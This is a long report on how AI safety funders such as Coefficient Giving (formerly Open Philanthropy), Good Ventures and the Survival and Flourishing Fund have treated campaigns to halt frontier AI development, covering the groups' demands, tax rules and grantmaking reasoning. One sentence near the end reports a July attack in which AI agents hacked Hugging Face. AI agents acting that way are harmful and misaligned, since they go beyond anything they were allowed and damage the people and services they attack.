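# How philanthropic funders have treated campaigns to halt AI development

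## What halt campaigners want and who pays for AI safety work

AI safety is the field that tries to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, up to and including human extinction. Much of its money comes from philanthropy, mostly from a few people who grew rich in technology. Some people in the field think safety research will not be ready in time and want governments to stop companies from building more powerful systems until it is. Halt advocacy means campaigning or lobbying for such a stop, usually through an international agreement. The stop would apply to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day, but not to most other software.

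### What the campaigners ask for

The demand first reached a wide public in March 2023, days after OpenAI released GPT-4, with the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). Its signatories, 31,810 by the institute's count, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted governments to step in only if the companies failed to act quickly, and they said they were not seeking a pause on AI development in general. They asked laboratories and outside experts to use the time to write shared safety rules, but no major developer paused its training.

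PauseAI, a protest movement that began the same year, also called for a pause but set no time limit. In the October 2024 version of its proposal, PauseAI (2024) asks for a treaty among all UN member states and an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. The agency would approve large training runs and the release of finished models. States would permit the training of general systems more powerful than GPT-4 only if developers could guarantee their safety. A system would count as more powerful if it had more than 10^12 parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations in training, or was expected to exceed GPT-4's abilities. If nobody ever solved alignment, the problem of making an AI system reliably pursue the goals people intend, the training ban would never end. GPT-4 was at the frontier in March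 2023, but by October 2024 several companies were selling stronger models, so the rule would have barred them from training those models again.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, has a harsher aim but a milder interim request. It aims to persuade major powers "to shut down the development of frontier AI systems worldwide" (MIRI, 2024). Until they agree, it wants governments and laboratories to install an "off-switch". Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, written for MIRI's technical governance team, distinguish an Off Switch from a Halt. The Off Switch is the technical, legal and institutional machinery that would let the world stop frontier AI on demand. The Halt is a global moratorium on developing and deploying frontier systems until the field has justified confidence that work can resume without catastrophe, which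 they think could take decades of research. They argue that even governments that doubt the case for a Halt should want the Off Switch, because the same monitoring powers would help against terrorism and geopolitical instability. Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, made a similar point to Canadian members of parliament, telling them that an off-switch "doesn't mean it would shut down all AI development", according to testimony reproduced on openparliament.ca.

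MIRI's team has since drafted an agreement. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the scale of AI training and prohibit dangerous research. They emphasize verification because the parties do not trust each other. People could keep using today's AI applications. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist. MIRI does not want the halt to be permanent, and wrote in 2024 that never building smarter-than-human systems would be tragic.

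On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a one-sentence call to prohibit the development of superintelligence. The prohibition would last until there was broad scientific consensus that the work could be done safely and controllably, and strong public support for it. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), the institute's account of the launch, defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The demand is narrower than PauseAI's because systems below that level would stay legal.

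Signatories disagree about what the statement calls for. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, described it as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, presented it as an unequivocal call for a global ban, in contrast to the temporary pause proposed in 2023. The wording does not settle the matter because it does not specify who would judge whether a consensus exists. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* reports that the policy writer Dean Ball and others objected to the lack of detail about how a moratorium would work. The blogger Scott Alexander and others replied that a statement of consensus can motivate people to develop the detail. The statement had more than 50,000 signatures when the newsletter appeared, and the institute's website later showed 134,015.

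Only the 2023 letter asked for a pause in the everyday sense, with a stated minimum length. The later demands are for a halt that would last until some condition is met, however long that takes, even where the campaigners call it a "pause".

### The groups

PauseAI is a network of national groups coordinated by PauseAI Global. Its strategy is based on the idea that politicians who already accept its argument will not act until voters press them. In a funding appeal, PauseAI Global cites a member of the European Parliament who agreed with its position at a Brussels conference in February 2026 but asked for more public support. The appeal also reported that the organization had spent less than $600,000 since 2023 building a presence in more than 15 countries, and had enough money to last until October 2026. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has since recommended about $1.5 million for it.

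PauseAI US is a separate legal entity from PauseAI Global, with its own director, Holly Elmore, an evolutionary biologist by training. It organizes volunteers and lobbies lawmakers, and says it is separate partly because it has to follow American lobbying law. A $100,000 fundraiser covered more than a third of its 2025 costs, which implies a budget of less than $300,000 that year. One commenter on PauseAI Global's appeal argued that nobody can evaluate PauseAI Global without looking at what PauseAI US does. Staff replied that they would say more about the shared history later.

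MIRI was founded in 2000 and did technical research for about two decades before turning to public warning and policy. It leaves protests to other groups. Two of its leaders, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, published the bestseller *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. MIRI (2025) expected to spend about $7.1 million that year.

Since mid-2025 ControlAI, founded by Andrea Miotti, has been asking members of the US Congress and their staff for a global prohibition on superintelligence, and it runs similar campaigns in Britain, Canada and Germany. *ControlAI 2025 Impact Report* (Miotti 2026) gives a total of 279 lawmakers and more than 90 US congressional offices as of March 2026.

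The Future of Life Institute, founded in 2014 and with more than 35 full-time staff, is both a campaigner and a funder. Besides the two open letters, it launched Protect What's Human, a campaign for AI regulation, in February 2026, with a budget it described as multimillion-dollar.

The Center for AI Policy, a Washington group that has since closed, wanted a licensing law that would require developers to get a government permit before building or releasing a powerful model. The government would grant the permit to developers that met set conditions. PauseAI's proposed treaty agency would also issue approvals. But a licensing system could already approve companies that take reasonable precautions, whereas PauseAI thinks nobody can yet give the guarantee it requires.

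### The funders

Good Ventures is the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Its main adviser is the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. According to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), it directed more than $1 billion in 2025 across all its causes, including global health and farm animal welfare, and more than $200 million of this came from donors other than Good Ventures. Its technical AI safety team made over 200 grants totaling $157 million, up from $46 million in 2024. The team's 2025 grants came to more than 250 times what PauseAI Global reported spending in its whole existence.

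The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) describes itself as a "virtual fund". It collects applications, has independent assessors evaluate them using a method called the S-process, and passes the recommendations to donors, chiefly Jaan Tallinn, an engineer who helped build Skype. It allocated $34.33 million in 2025, about $29 million of it for AI, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025). For the 2026 Main Round, SFF had estimated $14 million to $28 million but now expects donors to distribute $63.64 million. It lists Moskovitz as a funder alongside Tallinn.

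The Future of Life Institute also gives through SFF. Its grants in a 2024 round for hardware to help verify how people use AI chips totaled $1 million, nearly half of it for the University of Southern California.

Smaller pooled funds take money from many donors and let a few specialists choose the grants. One of them, the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, received $530,000 through SFF in 2024.

Individual donors matter most to the groups that large funders pass over. MIRI's public appeal at the end of 2025 raised just over $1.8 million and secured a $1.6 million matching grant from SFF, but the total was still well short of the $6 million target. A single gift can make up a large share of a small group's budget. One commenter on a PauseAI US fundraising post reported giving $90,000.

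### Why research is easier to fund than lobbying

Most American groups in this field take one of two legal forms under the US tax code. Donors to a 501(c)(3), the ordinary charity, can deduct their gifts from taxable income, but the charity must stay out of election campaigns and limit its lobbying. A 501(c)(4), or social welfare organization, may lobby without limit for its cause, but its donors get no deduction.

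By default, charities face only a vague limit that lobbying must not form a "substantial part" of what they do. A charity can instead choose a fixed scale, which lets it spend on lobbying 20% of its first $500,000 of yearly spending, 15% of the next $500,000, 10% of the next $500,000 and 5% of the rest, up to a total of $1 million. No more than a quarter of this allowance may go to appeals that urge the public to contact legislators about a bill. On a budget of $300,000, about the most PauseAI US could have had for 2025, the scale allows $60,000 for lobbying, including up to $15,000 for such appeals. On MIRI's $7.1 million, it allows roughly $505,000.

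Legally, lobbying covers only attempts to influence specific legislation, so a charity uses up none of its lobbying allowance by telling members of Congress that superintelligence would kill everyone, provided it takes no position on a bill. For private foundations, Treasury regulations count a proposed treaty as legislation only once the president's representatives begin to negotiate it. Much of the argument for an international halt therefore counts as education for now, but it will count as lobbying if the campaign gets negotiations started.

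Private foundations face stricter rules than the charities they support. A foundation that spends money on lobbying, or earmarks a grant for it, owes a 20% tax on that money. It may give general support to a charity that lobbies if it does not earmark the money for lobbying. If it gives to a 501(c)(4), it must restrict the grant to charitable work, vet the recipient beforehand and collect reports afterwards. A grant to a university laboratory for alignment research involves almost none of these requirements. Wealthy individuals who forgo the tax deduction also avoid most of them, which is why lobbying groups depend so much on personal money.

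Some organizations pair a 501(c)(3) with a 501(c)(4). Humans in Control, a grassroots group that Vael Gates founded in January 2026, does this and assigns public education and volunteer training to its 501(c)(3) (HIC 2026). The Center for AI Safety has a separate Action Fund for political work, and in 2024 SFF recommended $1,146,000 for the charity and $1,621,000 for the Action Fund. ControlAI operates in the United States only as a 501(c)(4). PauseAI US is a 501(c)(3) that lobbies within the legal limits, but Elmore's *Please vote for PauseAI US in the Donation Election* describes it as a political organization shut out of many common charitable funding sources. Tax law cannot fully explain this exclusion, because a foundation may lawfully give such a group general support.

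### Three bets for a pessimist

Many supporters of a halt think nobody is likely to solve alignment before companies build superhuman systems. Someone with that view can put money or a career behind halt advocacy, in the hope that governments will give researchers more time. Another option is to support human intelligence enhancement, through genetics or other biological means, so that more capable people can work on alignment later. This would probably take decades, so a halt would help it a great deal. The remaining option is to work inside or close to the AI companies, on the assumption that the race will go on and that good safety staff can still improve the odds. This work pays far better than the other options. Coefficient Giving's chief executive writes that some of the people he tries to recruit see safety jobs at large AI companies, where they could earn millions of dollars a year,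 as about as useful as making grants.

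## How Open Philanthropy decides which AI grants to make

Open Philanthropy's staff look for promising projects, investigate them and recommend grants to a donor, who decides whether to pay for them with its own money. For years the donor was nearly always Good Ventures, and people simply said that Open Philanthropy "funded" a group. A halt group, one whose main work is halt advocacy, may miss out on a grant because there is no open call to answer, because staff turn it down, or because staff recommend it but no donor is willing to pay.

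### The application

Until early 2026, Coefficient Giving ran a standing *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, open to anyone in any country. It covered six subjects: technical tools for governance, government policy, the policies of frontier companies, international governance, law, and analysis of how AI might develop and cause a catastrophe. Staff would also consider exceptional proposals on other subjects related to catastrophic risk.

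Parts of the halt agenda fit this list. The international governance heading covered work to develop and test paths to multilateral agreements, so a draft treaty like the one Scher and colleagues wrote for MIRI looks eligible. Research on how to track AI chips, which any verified halt would need, fell under technical tools. The heading on company policy included "if-then commitments", which are promises to take a set step, such as suspending development, if a model is found to have a specified dangerous ability. Protest, volunteer organizing and lobbying were not on the list. A group that mainly did these things could ask for general support or apply under "other projects", whose examples included conferences, an incident database and a website tracking companies' promises. Staff warned that applications in that category were less likely to succeed.

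Applicants first submitted an expression of interest, a short form meant to take no more than an hour. Staff mainly looked for a plausible account of how the work would reduce catastrophic risk, a record of managing similar work, and good strategic judgment. They aimed to answer most applicants within a week but usually gave no feedback, so a group campaigning for a halt that was rejected at this stage could not tell whether staff doubted its strategy, its record or its people.

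Applicants who passed wrote a full proposal, which took two to six hours. If staff liked it, one of them opened an investigation and worked out the final plan and budget with the applicant. At this stage staff also looked at how the project could backfire. They accepted some risk, but they wanted applicants to know which risks mattered most. For a protest group, an obvious risk is that a protest could alienate politicians and set its cause back.

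Grant size was another obstacle. Coefficient Giving usually preferred first grants of $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years. It wanted other funders to handle smaller requests, though it would consider ones they had rejected. Its smallest usual grant would have roughly doubled PauseAI Global's annual spending of about $200,000, and PauseAI US was in only a slightly better position.

Applications for general support, which is money an organization can spend as it likes, had to meet a higher standard than applications for project grants. Staff expected an organization's plans to follow closely from its past successes, and they steered anyone changing course towards a project grant. That would have been a problem for MIRI after it turned from research to campaigning. New organizations with several aims were usually out of scope. The higher standard affects lobbying groups more than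 research labs, because tax law discourages foundations from earmarking money for lobbying, while a lab can ask for money for an experiment.

Coefficient Giving had hoped to keep the call open indefinitely but closed it on 25 January 2026 so that staff could spend more time finding critical gaps themselves. It expected to keep increasing its AI governance grants and thought further calls likely, but by July 2026 it had not announced a date for one. A group campaigning to halt AI development therefore now depends largely on staff seeking it out for a policy grant.

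### The funding bar

Staff had no quota of grants to fill and meant to fund, or recommend to another donor, every application above their bar. The idea behind the bar, as chief executive Alexander Berger describes it in his March 2026 letter for Coefficient Giving, is that an extra dollar should do roughly as much good in any of the organization's funds, and if it does not, money should move to where it does more. An opportunity that clears the bar should get funded whether or not it fits the funder's own strategy. A group campaigning for a halt could therefore qualify in principle, but someone has to estimate how much good a treaty campaign does per dollar, and that estimate depends heavily on how likely the estimator thinks a treaty is.

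In late 2024, Luke Muehlhauser, whose team handles AI governance and policy, publicly responded to what he considered misconceptions about his work. He wrote that Open Philanthropy declines the vast majority of the opportunities it sees, for many reasons, and that most of the guesses he had seen about why it declined particular projects were wrong. Often staff thought a project was good but that another funder suited it better, or they had other priorities that quarter. A grant also did not mean that they endorsed everything the recipient did. He added that staff on the AI teams often disagreed about which grants cleared the bar and had never decided by majority vote. A group campaigning for a halt could therefore have supporters inside the organization and still not be recommended for a grant.

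If Muehlhauser is right, an outsider can infer almost nothing about Open Philanthropy's attitude to a halt from a single refusal. Crowded schedules might explain why staff passed over PauseAI in a given quarter, but they would be a less convincing explanation for several years of refusals to similar groups.

He did give a general reason why advocacy gets a small share of the money. Staff were very uncertain about how large the risk from AI is, which dangers matter most, when the worst might come and what would help. So most of the funding had gone to training people and to basic knowledge, such as Epoch AI's research on trends in the field. Less had gone to groups that argue for specific interventions, and a worldwide stop to frontier development is among the most specific.

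According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy, Open Philanthropy has given more than $580 million towards building a field of researchers who study catastrophic risks from AI, including $30 million in 2017 to OpenAI, then a little-known nonprofit laboratory. Berger's favourite example of an early bet is a training programme for safety researchers, now called MATS, which received $250,000 in 2019, when it was a student side project. Its first cohort had five fellows, and it now runs several cohorts a year of around 100 each.

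Uncertainty about the dangers of AI is a good reason to fund research, because better knowledge is useful whichever danger turns out to be real. It is a weaker reason to avoid funding campaigns for a halt, since supporters of a halt can argue that the same uncertainty is a reason to want a way to stop development.

Open Philanthropy does support advocacy in other areas. In his letter, Berger counts early support for pro-housing campaigners among its successes, along with campaigns to get companies to treat farm animals better. On housing, many academics already agreed that zoning rules pushed up prices, and almost nobody was organizing to change them. On AI, Muehlhauser thought experts had not yet agreed on the problem or the solution. Someone confident that a halt is the solution will see the two cases as much more alike.

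Muehlhauser wrote that AI companies were creating enormous risks and that their safety precautions were inadequate, and he wanted substantial regulation. He said several grantees regularly criticized leading companies, though he thought this happened too rarely. Grantees had also promoted policies that nearly every frontier company opposed, and they often disagreed with one another. Open Philanthropy had funded hundreds of people who rejected basic premises of its work, including some who doubted that AI could cause a global catastrophe. When readers questioned how common criticism of the companies was, he posted a list of examples, then removed two journalists because their publication had never received Open Philanthropy money. By his account, neither criticizing AI companies nor disagreeing with the funder disqualifies an applicant, but he did not discuss campaigns for a halt.

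### The donor's decision

A recommendation goes to Good Ventures or to one of more than 20 other donors who have asked to hear about work on catastrophic risk. Applicants to the AI governance call could refuse to let their materials be shared with these other donors, which would have left them with fewer potential funders. Every donor has its own preferences and restrictions. Muehlhauser described Good Ventures as among the most open and flexible of the AI donors his organization advised. He wrote that the others decline most of its recommendations, but that taken together the recommendations often lead to a grant.

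Those two claims are compatible. If five donors each accept one recommendation in five and decide independently, the chance that at least one accepts a given recommendation is about 67%. But donors who share a worry, for example about being associated with protesters, will tend to refuse the same applicants, so trying five of them may be little better than trying one. A critic who commented on Muehlhauser's post guessed that most grants Good Ventures would not make never found another donor, but would not have been surprised if 60% had.

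A donor's limits can rule out a whole category of grants, as happened with some right-of-centre policy work. Muehlhauser had written that his team regularly recommended such work to "several funders", and a reader noticed that he had not named Good Ventures. He then confirmed that Good Ventures had told staff some time earlier that it was not the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre AI policy advocacy, although the boundaries were fuzzy and might change. He thought this made little practical difference, because other donors had millions of dollars available, maybe tens of millions, and his team had found few opportunities good enough to fund. The reader did not believe this and argued that the team rarely met the people who could do the work.

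The reader who spotted the omission accepted that donors may decline work that conflicts with their values. But the reader argued that when one donor matters so much to a field, people in it need to know what that donor will not fund, because someone who learns that their niche is excluded might do more good by taking a well-paid job and donating. The same applies to anyone thinking of starting a halt group. Open Philanthropy did have such a limit in the right-of-centre case, and the public learned of it only because someone asked.

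### Good Ventures narrows its giving

Good Ventures announced in 2024 that it would leave a handful of sub-causes that made up less than 5% of its annual grantmaking, and that by default it would not take up new causes in the near term. It still planned to increase its giving through Open Philanthropy in the areas it kept. It wanted to concentrate on a smaller set of strategies that its leaders believed in and had the time and energy to engage with. In replies to critics online, Moskovitz cited non-financial burdens.

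The announcement did not list the sub-causes. A commenter who knew some of them listed wild animal welfare, the welfare of invertebrates such as farmed shrimp, the possible moral status of digital minds, and gene editing, but not advocacy for halting AI development. Another participant said that some of the affected work related to AI. Open Philanthropy apologized to the grantees who lost support and called such heavy reliance on one funder a structural risk, above all for work on global catastrophes.

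The amounts were small, but the decision changed what staff had to consider. Open Philanthropy said it would set a higher bar for grants that could take up Good Ventures' limited time and attention. A cheap, well-run project could be rejected because it would take too much of the donors' attention. This standard could count against groups campaigning to halt AI. A $200,000 grant to a protest movement would be a tiny part of the budget, but it might bring Moskovitz more angry messages than a $20 million grant to a university.

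The critic who commented on Muehlhauser's post said that Good Ventures had almost never rejected Open Philanthropy's recommendations, so outsiders could treat the staff's judgment and the donor's decision as the same thing. After 2024, the critic argued, Open Philanthropy was better understood as a middleman, and people should stop writing "Open Philanthropy is funding X". Muehlhauser agreed, and his team was already changing its own usage.

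Muehlhauser and the critic disagreed about how much staff opinion had decided grants before the change. The critic said that when Open Philanthropy passed over a grant in that period, one could assume that most of its staff did not rate it above the grants they recommended. Muehlhauser replied that this had never been true, because staff disagreed so much. The critic answered that staff members had said otherwise in long conversations until late 2023. Neither published anything that would let an outsider check.

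The critic also suspected that staff estimates would drift towards the donor's tastes, because an adviser has an incentive not to keep disagreeing with its main client. This was a guess, and the critic cited no grant that had been affected. A related allegation was that publicly criticizing Good Ventures or Moskovitz could hurt an applicant's chances. Moskovitz had addressed a similar concern in the 2024 discussion. Relying on another participant's account of how people in the field felt, he accepted that his decisions had had a chilling effect. He said he had not intended it and would try to reduce it.

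The same discussion also covered why Good Ventures had so few rivals. An organizer of Lightspeed Grants, a programme to help more donors give to the field, complained that Open Philanthropy had refused to fund the programme and discouraged the work. Moskovitz replied that he was sorry if staff had done so and that he too wanted more funders. He said the field had recently lost time in finding them, and he accepted much of the responsibility.

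Good Ventures later loosened its limits. In an update dated 1 October 2025, Open Philanthropy reported that it was again open to funding work on digital minds and would consider a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy proposals, case by case. It did not mention advocacy for halting AI development in the update.

### How much of the money still comes from Good Ventures

A refusal by Good Ventures matters less if other donors now supply a large part of the money. In a reply to Muehlhauser's clarification, the critic estimated that Good Ventures provided at least 95% of the giving that Open Philanthropy influenced, and expected that share to hold. Muehlhauser replied that this was not true, particularly for his own team. The critic then offered to bet that the 2024 share was above 90%, excluding money that other donors would have given anyway. The critic's best guess for the whole organization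 remained 95%, but the critic conceded that the share could be substantially lower in AI governance.

Muehlhauser declined to argue further and pointed to the example of a project that several donors had funded together. The critic calculated that donors other than Good Ventures were putting in about $20 million a year for four years, and that Open Philanthropy deserved perhaps half the credit, or $10 million a year. Good Ventures was giving about $600 million a year on Open Philanthropy's advice, so Open Philanthropy would need roughly three such projects every year to lift the outside share above 5%, and the critic knew of no others.

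The sums are right, but they cover only the projects the critic had heard of. Muehlhauser had written in the same post that in the past year Open Philanthropy had moved tens of millions of dollars from other donors to groups working on catastrophic risk, including some that Good Ventures had just stopped funding. Neither he nor the critic gave a total.

According to Berger's letter for 2025, over $200 million of that year's $1 billion or more came from other donors, so Good Ventures' share was around 80%. That share rises to about 89% if the adviser gets credit for only half of the outside money, as the critic assumed, and reaches 95% only if the adviser gets credit for about a fifth.

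According to the letter, total giving rose by more than half in 2025 and money from other donors more than doubled, so the 2024 total was probably about $650 million, with no more than about $100 million from other donors. Under the critic's half-credit rule, Good Ventures supplied about 92% of the 2024 money. The bet on more than 90% therefore looks sound for that year, though the 95% estimate was slightly high. The share has since fallen. These figures cover every cause from malaria to housing. Berger gives no breakdown for AI, and neither his figures nor the critic's show how much any donor gave to halt groups.

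The mix of donors may change much more. *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) reports that Coefficient Giving was on track to give away $2 billion in 2026. It also cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe that stock market listings by Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. Smith expects Coefficient Giving to be one of the two main channels for this money. Berger told Smith that he had basically no idea how much would come, because each Anthropic donor will decide individually. Chen (2026) notes in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* that Anthropic has since gone public. More donors would give halt groups more chances of funding, though many of the new donors would owe their fortunes to the companies that halt groups want to stop.

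### No published rule on halt groups

Coefficient Giving has no known published rule for or against funding groups that campaign to halt AI development. Its call for AI governance proposals neither excluded nor invited them. Staff expected many strong applicants to hold views very different from their own and welcomed proposals from across the political spectrum.

A group's absence from the public grants database is only weak evidence that it received nothing. Coefficient Giving says in its privacy policy that it publishes many grants but makes exceptions where publication could create safety risks, for instance for people working in sensitive political or legal environments. The database may also omit grants that other donors made on Coefficient Giving's advice.

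Berger's public statements in 2026 are general. In the March letter he wrote that Coefficient Giving had no single theory of how to make AI go well and was spreading its bets on work that seemed good across many possible futures. A campaign for a halt fits that approach poorly, because most of its value lies in futures where alignment fails. Berger admitted that AI had repeatedly progressed faster than he expected, and he described new efforts to prepare for the possibility that very powerful systems arrive soon. He also warned that working with more donors would tempt the organization to be more cautious. He wanted it to keep making bets that look strange and to approve lower-risk grants faster, though a grant to a halt group is unlikely to count as lower-risk.

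In an interview with Smith published on 3 September, Berger called building guardrails for AI "a really natural role for philanthropy to play", saying that government moves more slowly and companies should not regulate themselves. They discussed the example of Redwood Research, a safety laboratory that received $36 million from Coefficient Giving in November 2025. OpenAI had brought in Redwood to help analyse a July attack in which AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Berger saw such groups as a source of experts whom regulators could later hire. He also said that being weird is a drawback, but that philanthropy is well suited to causes with a strong ethical argument and no majority behind them. Halt campaigners could quote that in a grant application, although Berger was talking about shrimp welfare and global health.

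Later that month the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI agreed that the industry should "pace the frontier", as Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 451* describes it. No response from Coefficient Giving has come to light. Its new initiative that month, *Project Tailwind*, calls for founders to start ambitious AI safety organizations and was already online on 9 September, before the agreement. Astral Codex Ten reports that it offers up to $2 million to develop an idea and up to $20 million to build an organization, with more for exceptional teams. All of the money is for technical safety or the infrastructure around it, so a founder who wanted to campaign for a halt would not fit the call.

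## The reasons funders give for keeping their distance

Coefficient Giving has published no rule on halt groups, so the reasons for its caution come from individuals. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, explained his doubts about a pause in 2023. A member of its AI governance staff who posts online as tlevin has written about how radical demands affect policymakers, and Moskovitz has described how unusual grants have burdened him. Karnofsky and tlevin said they were speaking for themselves. None of the three was explaining why Open Philanthropy had turned down a particular halt group.

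In a discussion of the European Union's AI Act around the end of 2023, the staff member said Open Philanthropy had also funded AI policy advocacy by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, and by the policy writer Sam Hammond. He said the team had needed time to hire people who understood such work, and that he personally liked more advocacy projects than he thought Open Philanthropy should fund.

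### A badly designed pause

Karnofsky did not object to a halt in principle. In *We're Not Ready* (2023), he estimated a 10% to 90% risk that misaligned AI would end up running the world if companies developed world-transforming AI fairly soon and on something like their current path. He also saw a more than 10% chance that such AI would arrive within a few years, too soon for adequate protections.

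He wrote that if everyone shared his views, there would be a global pause, backed by regulation, on general improvements to AI beyond the best existing systems, production of the chips most useful for large training runs, and new algorithms that would help developers scale up. The pause would end when it was clear how to go a little further with negligible risk of catastrophe, and another might soon follow. He thought this could plausibly go on for decades. His ideal was close to the Halt that Barnett and Scher later described for MIRI.

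Karnofsky worried that campaigning for a full pause would instead produce what he called a "partial pause". Some countries might stop while others carried on, and researchers would move. Or governments might ban only large training runs. Chipmakers would keep making chips and researchers would keep improving algorithms, so when the ban ended, or companies found a way around it, progress could be much faster than if nobody had paused. The international race could also intensify. Karnofsky feared, too, that rules might be so full of loopholes that they worked as an honour system, with cautious developers dropping out and less cautious ones racing ahead. Lawmakers might even restrict the release of language models but not their training.

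He thought a moratorium passed by the US Congress on training runs above roughly the current frontier would probably be good if it had broad public support and was meant to last until science could put a convincing limit on the risks. He thought so even if enforcement at home was weak, there was no sign yet of enforcement abroad, and chips and algorithms were not limited, because the moratorium would show other countries how seriously America took the threat. He thought a pause by executive order would be bad if it had patchy enforcement and the same gaps, and the next administration would probably overturn it. He had little confidence in either judgment.

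The measure he favoured was national and had several of the gaps he feared. It differed from his bad example mainly in being legislation, having public backing and being more likely to last. A movement that builds public support makes that kind of measure more likely, so his argument counts more against quiet lobbying for an executive order than against PauseAI's kind of organizing.

How much the objection should worry a funder depends on how dangerous AI is without a pause. Call the probability of catastrophe in that case *r*. Suppose, as an extreme simplification, that a good pause removes the risk entirely and a bad one makes catastrophe certain. The good pause then gains *r* and the bad one loses 1 − *r*. If a campaign has probability *p* of producing the good pause and *q* of producing the bad one, it reduces risk overall when

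*p* × *r* > *q* × (1 − *r*).

If *r* is 10%, the bottom of Karnofsky's range, the good pause has to be more than nine times as likely as the bad one for the campaign to help. If *r* is 90%, the top of his range, the campaign helps even if the bad pause is eight times as likely as the good one. Real pauses would have much smaller effects in both directions, but the calculation shows why this objection rarely persuades pessimists, since a botched pause cannot make things much worse if catastrophe is already the likely outcome.

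PauseAI Global replies that it wants a binding international treaty, never a unilateral pause, and agrees that one country or company stopping alone is not a long-term solution. This clarifies its demand but doesn't address Karnofsky's worry about what legislators would do with it. PauseAI Global partly concedes the point by listing, among the ways the movement could fail, that the public might see it as Western and unilateral. Elmore has argued that "Pause NOW" is the clearest message and that trying to time a pause perfectly makes agreement harder. She may be right about campaigning, but a simple message gives legislators little guidance about loopholes. MIRI's draft agreement, which covers research as well as training, addresses loopholes more directly.

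Closing the loopholes also makes a pause harder to win. One reader of *We're Not Ready* thought the public might accept a limit on scaling but not a decade-long stop that included hardware, which would in effect dismantle the chip designer Nvidia and eliminate many jobs. Another answered that the damage would depend on the details. If governments required new monitoring technology in chips, for example, today's manufacturers might keep their lead by supplying it.

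In a footnote, Karnofsky said that at least someone should be trying pause advocacy. It would show how far campaigners could mobilize the public and what partial victories to expect. That gives even a funder who shares all his doubts a reason to pay for a small trial. One reader noted that Karnofsky had great influence over where hundreds of millions of dollars went, and was surprised by how quiet he and Open Philanthropy had been since the release of GPT-4.

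### Polarization and bad laws

The Open Philanthropy staff member also had doubts about the demand for a pause. He wrote that the public seemed fairly supportive, but that calling for one might backfire with the experts policymakers defer to. He thought it might also prompt useful discussion of narrower proposals. He was unsure what to think of Elmore's work and PauseAI. He praised a protest where activists gave Meta employees a research paper about open-source AI, but he worried that these campaigners sometimes overstated or simplified their claims.

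His wider concern applies to any AI campaign. He wanted the issue to stay reasonably bipartisan and advocates to avoid further alienating mainstream machine-learning researchers and people who work on bias and fairness in AI. He said that, other things being equal, advocacy should not make enemies, though he accepted that this would sometimes mean steep trade-offs. This is especially difficult for halt groups, because many of the researchers they would alienate do the work the groups want to stop.

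Some advocates would accept that drawback. One reader of *We're Not Ready* argued that a grassroots moral backlash could do almost everything regulation can. The reader thought stigma could shut the industry down for decades if the public came to see researchers, funders and suppliers as reckless. Cautious funders want to avoid this kind of politics. A second commenter likened it to the methods of the gun lobby and of campaigns against vaccines and genetically modified crops, and predicted that AI would end up like nuclear fission, with no way to undo the alarm.

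PauseAI Global uses language meant to appeal across the political mainstream, refuses to ally with groups it expects to foster violence, and requires chapters to accept a common charter and code of conduct. The global office can withdraw a chapter's right to use the name. Panellists from four political families spoke at its conference at the European Parliament in February 2026, and eight members attended.

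These safeguards are sensible, but there is little evidence yet of how they work under pressure. In its mid-2026 appeal, PauseAI Global said it had not finished bringing the chapters' web domains and social media accounts under central control. It organized its London march in February 2026 with groups focused on present-day harms from AI, and one of its campaigns now starts from the threat to jobs. Both bring in people who had not thought about extinction, but they also tie the cause to disputes that already divide voters. PauseAI Global says that marchers who came because of present harms ended up supporting a pause of their own accord. The safeguards do not bind PauseAI US, and PauseAI Global's staff admit that the shared name confuses people.

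Karnofsky also thought that the best regulation would be very hard to design. He preferred to start with rules that companies adopted themselves, learn from the faults and improve them, which is harder to do with a law. Within Open Philanthropy, though, tlevin disputed the general argument about bad laws. Responding to a post that called AI regulation advocacy harmful overall, tlevin said it had shown only that governments would regulate badly by default. To go further, it would need to show that AI policy was more likely to resemble the National Environmental Policy Act, an American law often blamed for slowing construction, than the Clean Air Act or the bans on leaded petrol. The post also assumed that nobody else would push for bad rules, but if others will, staying silent does not prevent those rules from passing.

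### Policymakers' limited attention

Many campaigners justify radical demands with the idea of the Overton window, the range of policies that people in politics take seriously. A call for a worldwide halt may fail but still make a licensing law look moderate. tlevin thinks AI safety advocates have relied on this idea too much, because policymakers have little time and judge proposals quickly by signs of credibility and consensus. An unreasonable-sounding demand can therefore make its supporters' allies look unreasonable too, and a licensing proposal might do worse because someone else had called for a halt.

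He had noticed that the more effective people in Washington tend to look for small wins. Each win is useful in itself and leaves less to ask for next time. But he knew of little systematic evidence on either side and asked readers for studies, preferably not individual cases, since people would only argue about which cases were comparable. He also thought an ideal movement might include both approaches. His argument therefore allows for funding a halt group, unless the group hurts its allies' reputation more than it helps their bargaining position. A funder who already pays for several moderate policy groups has more to lose from that damage.

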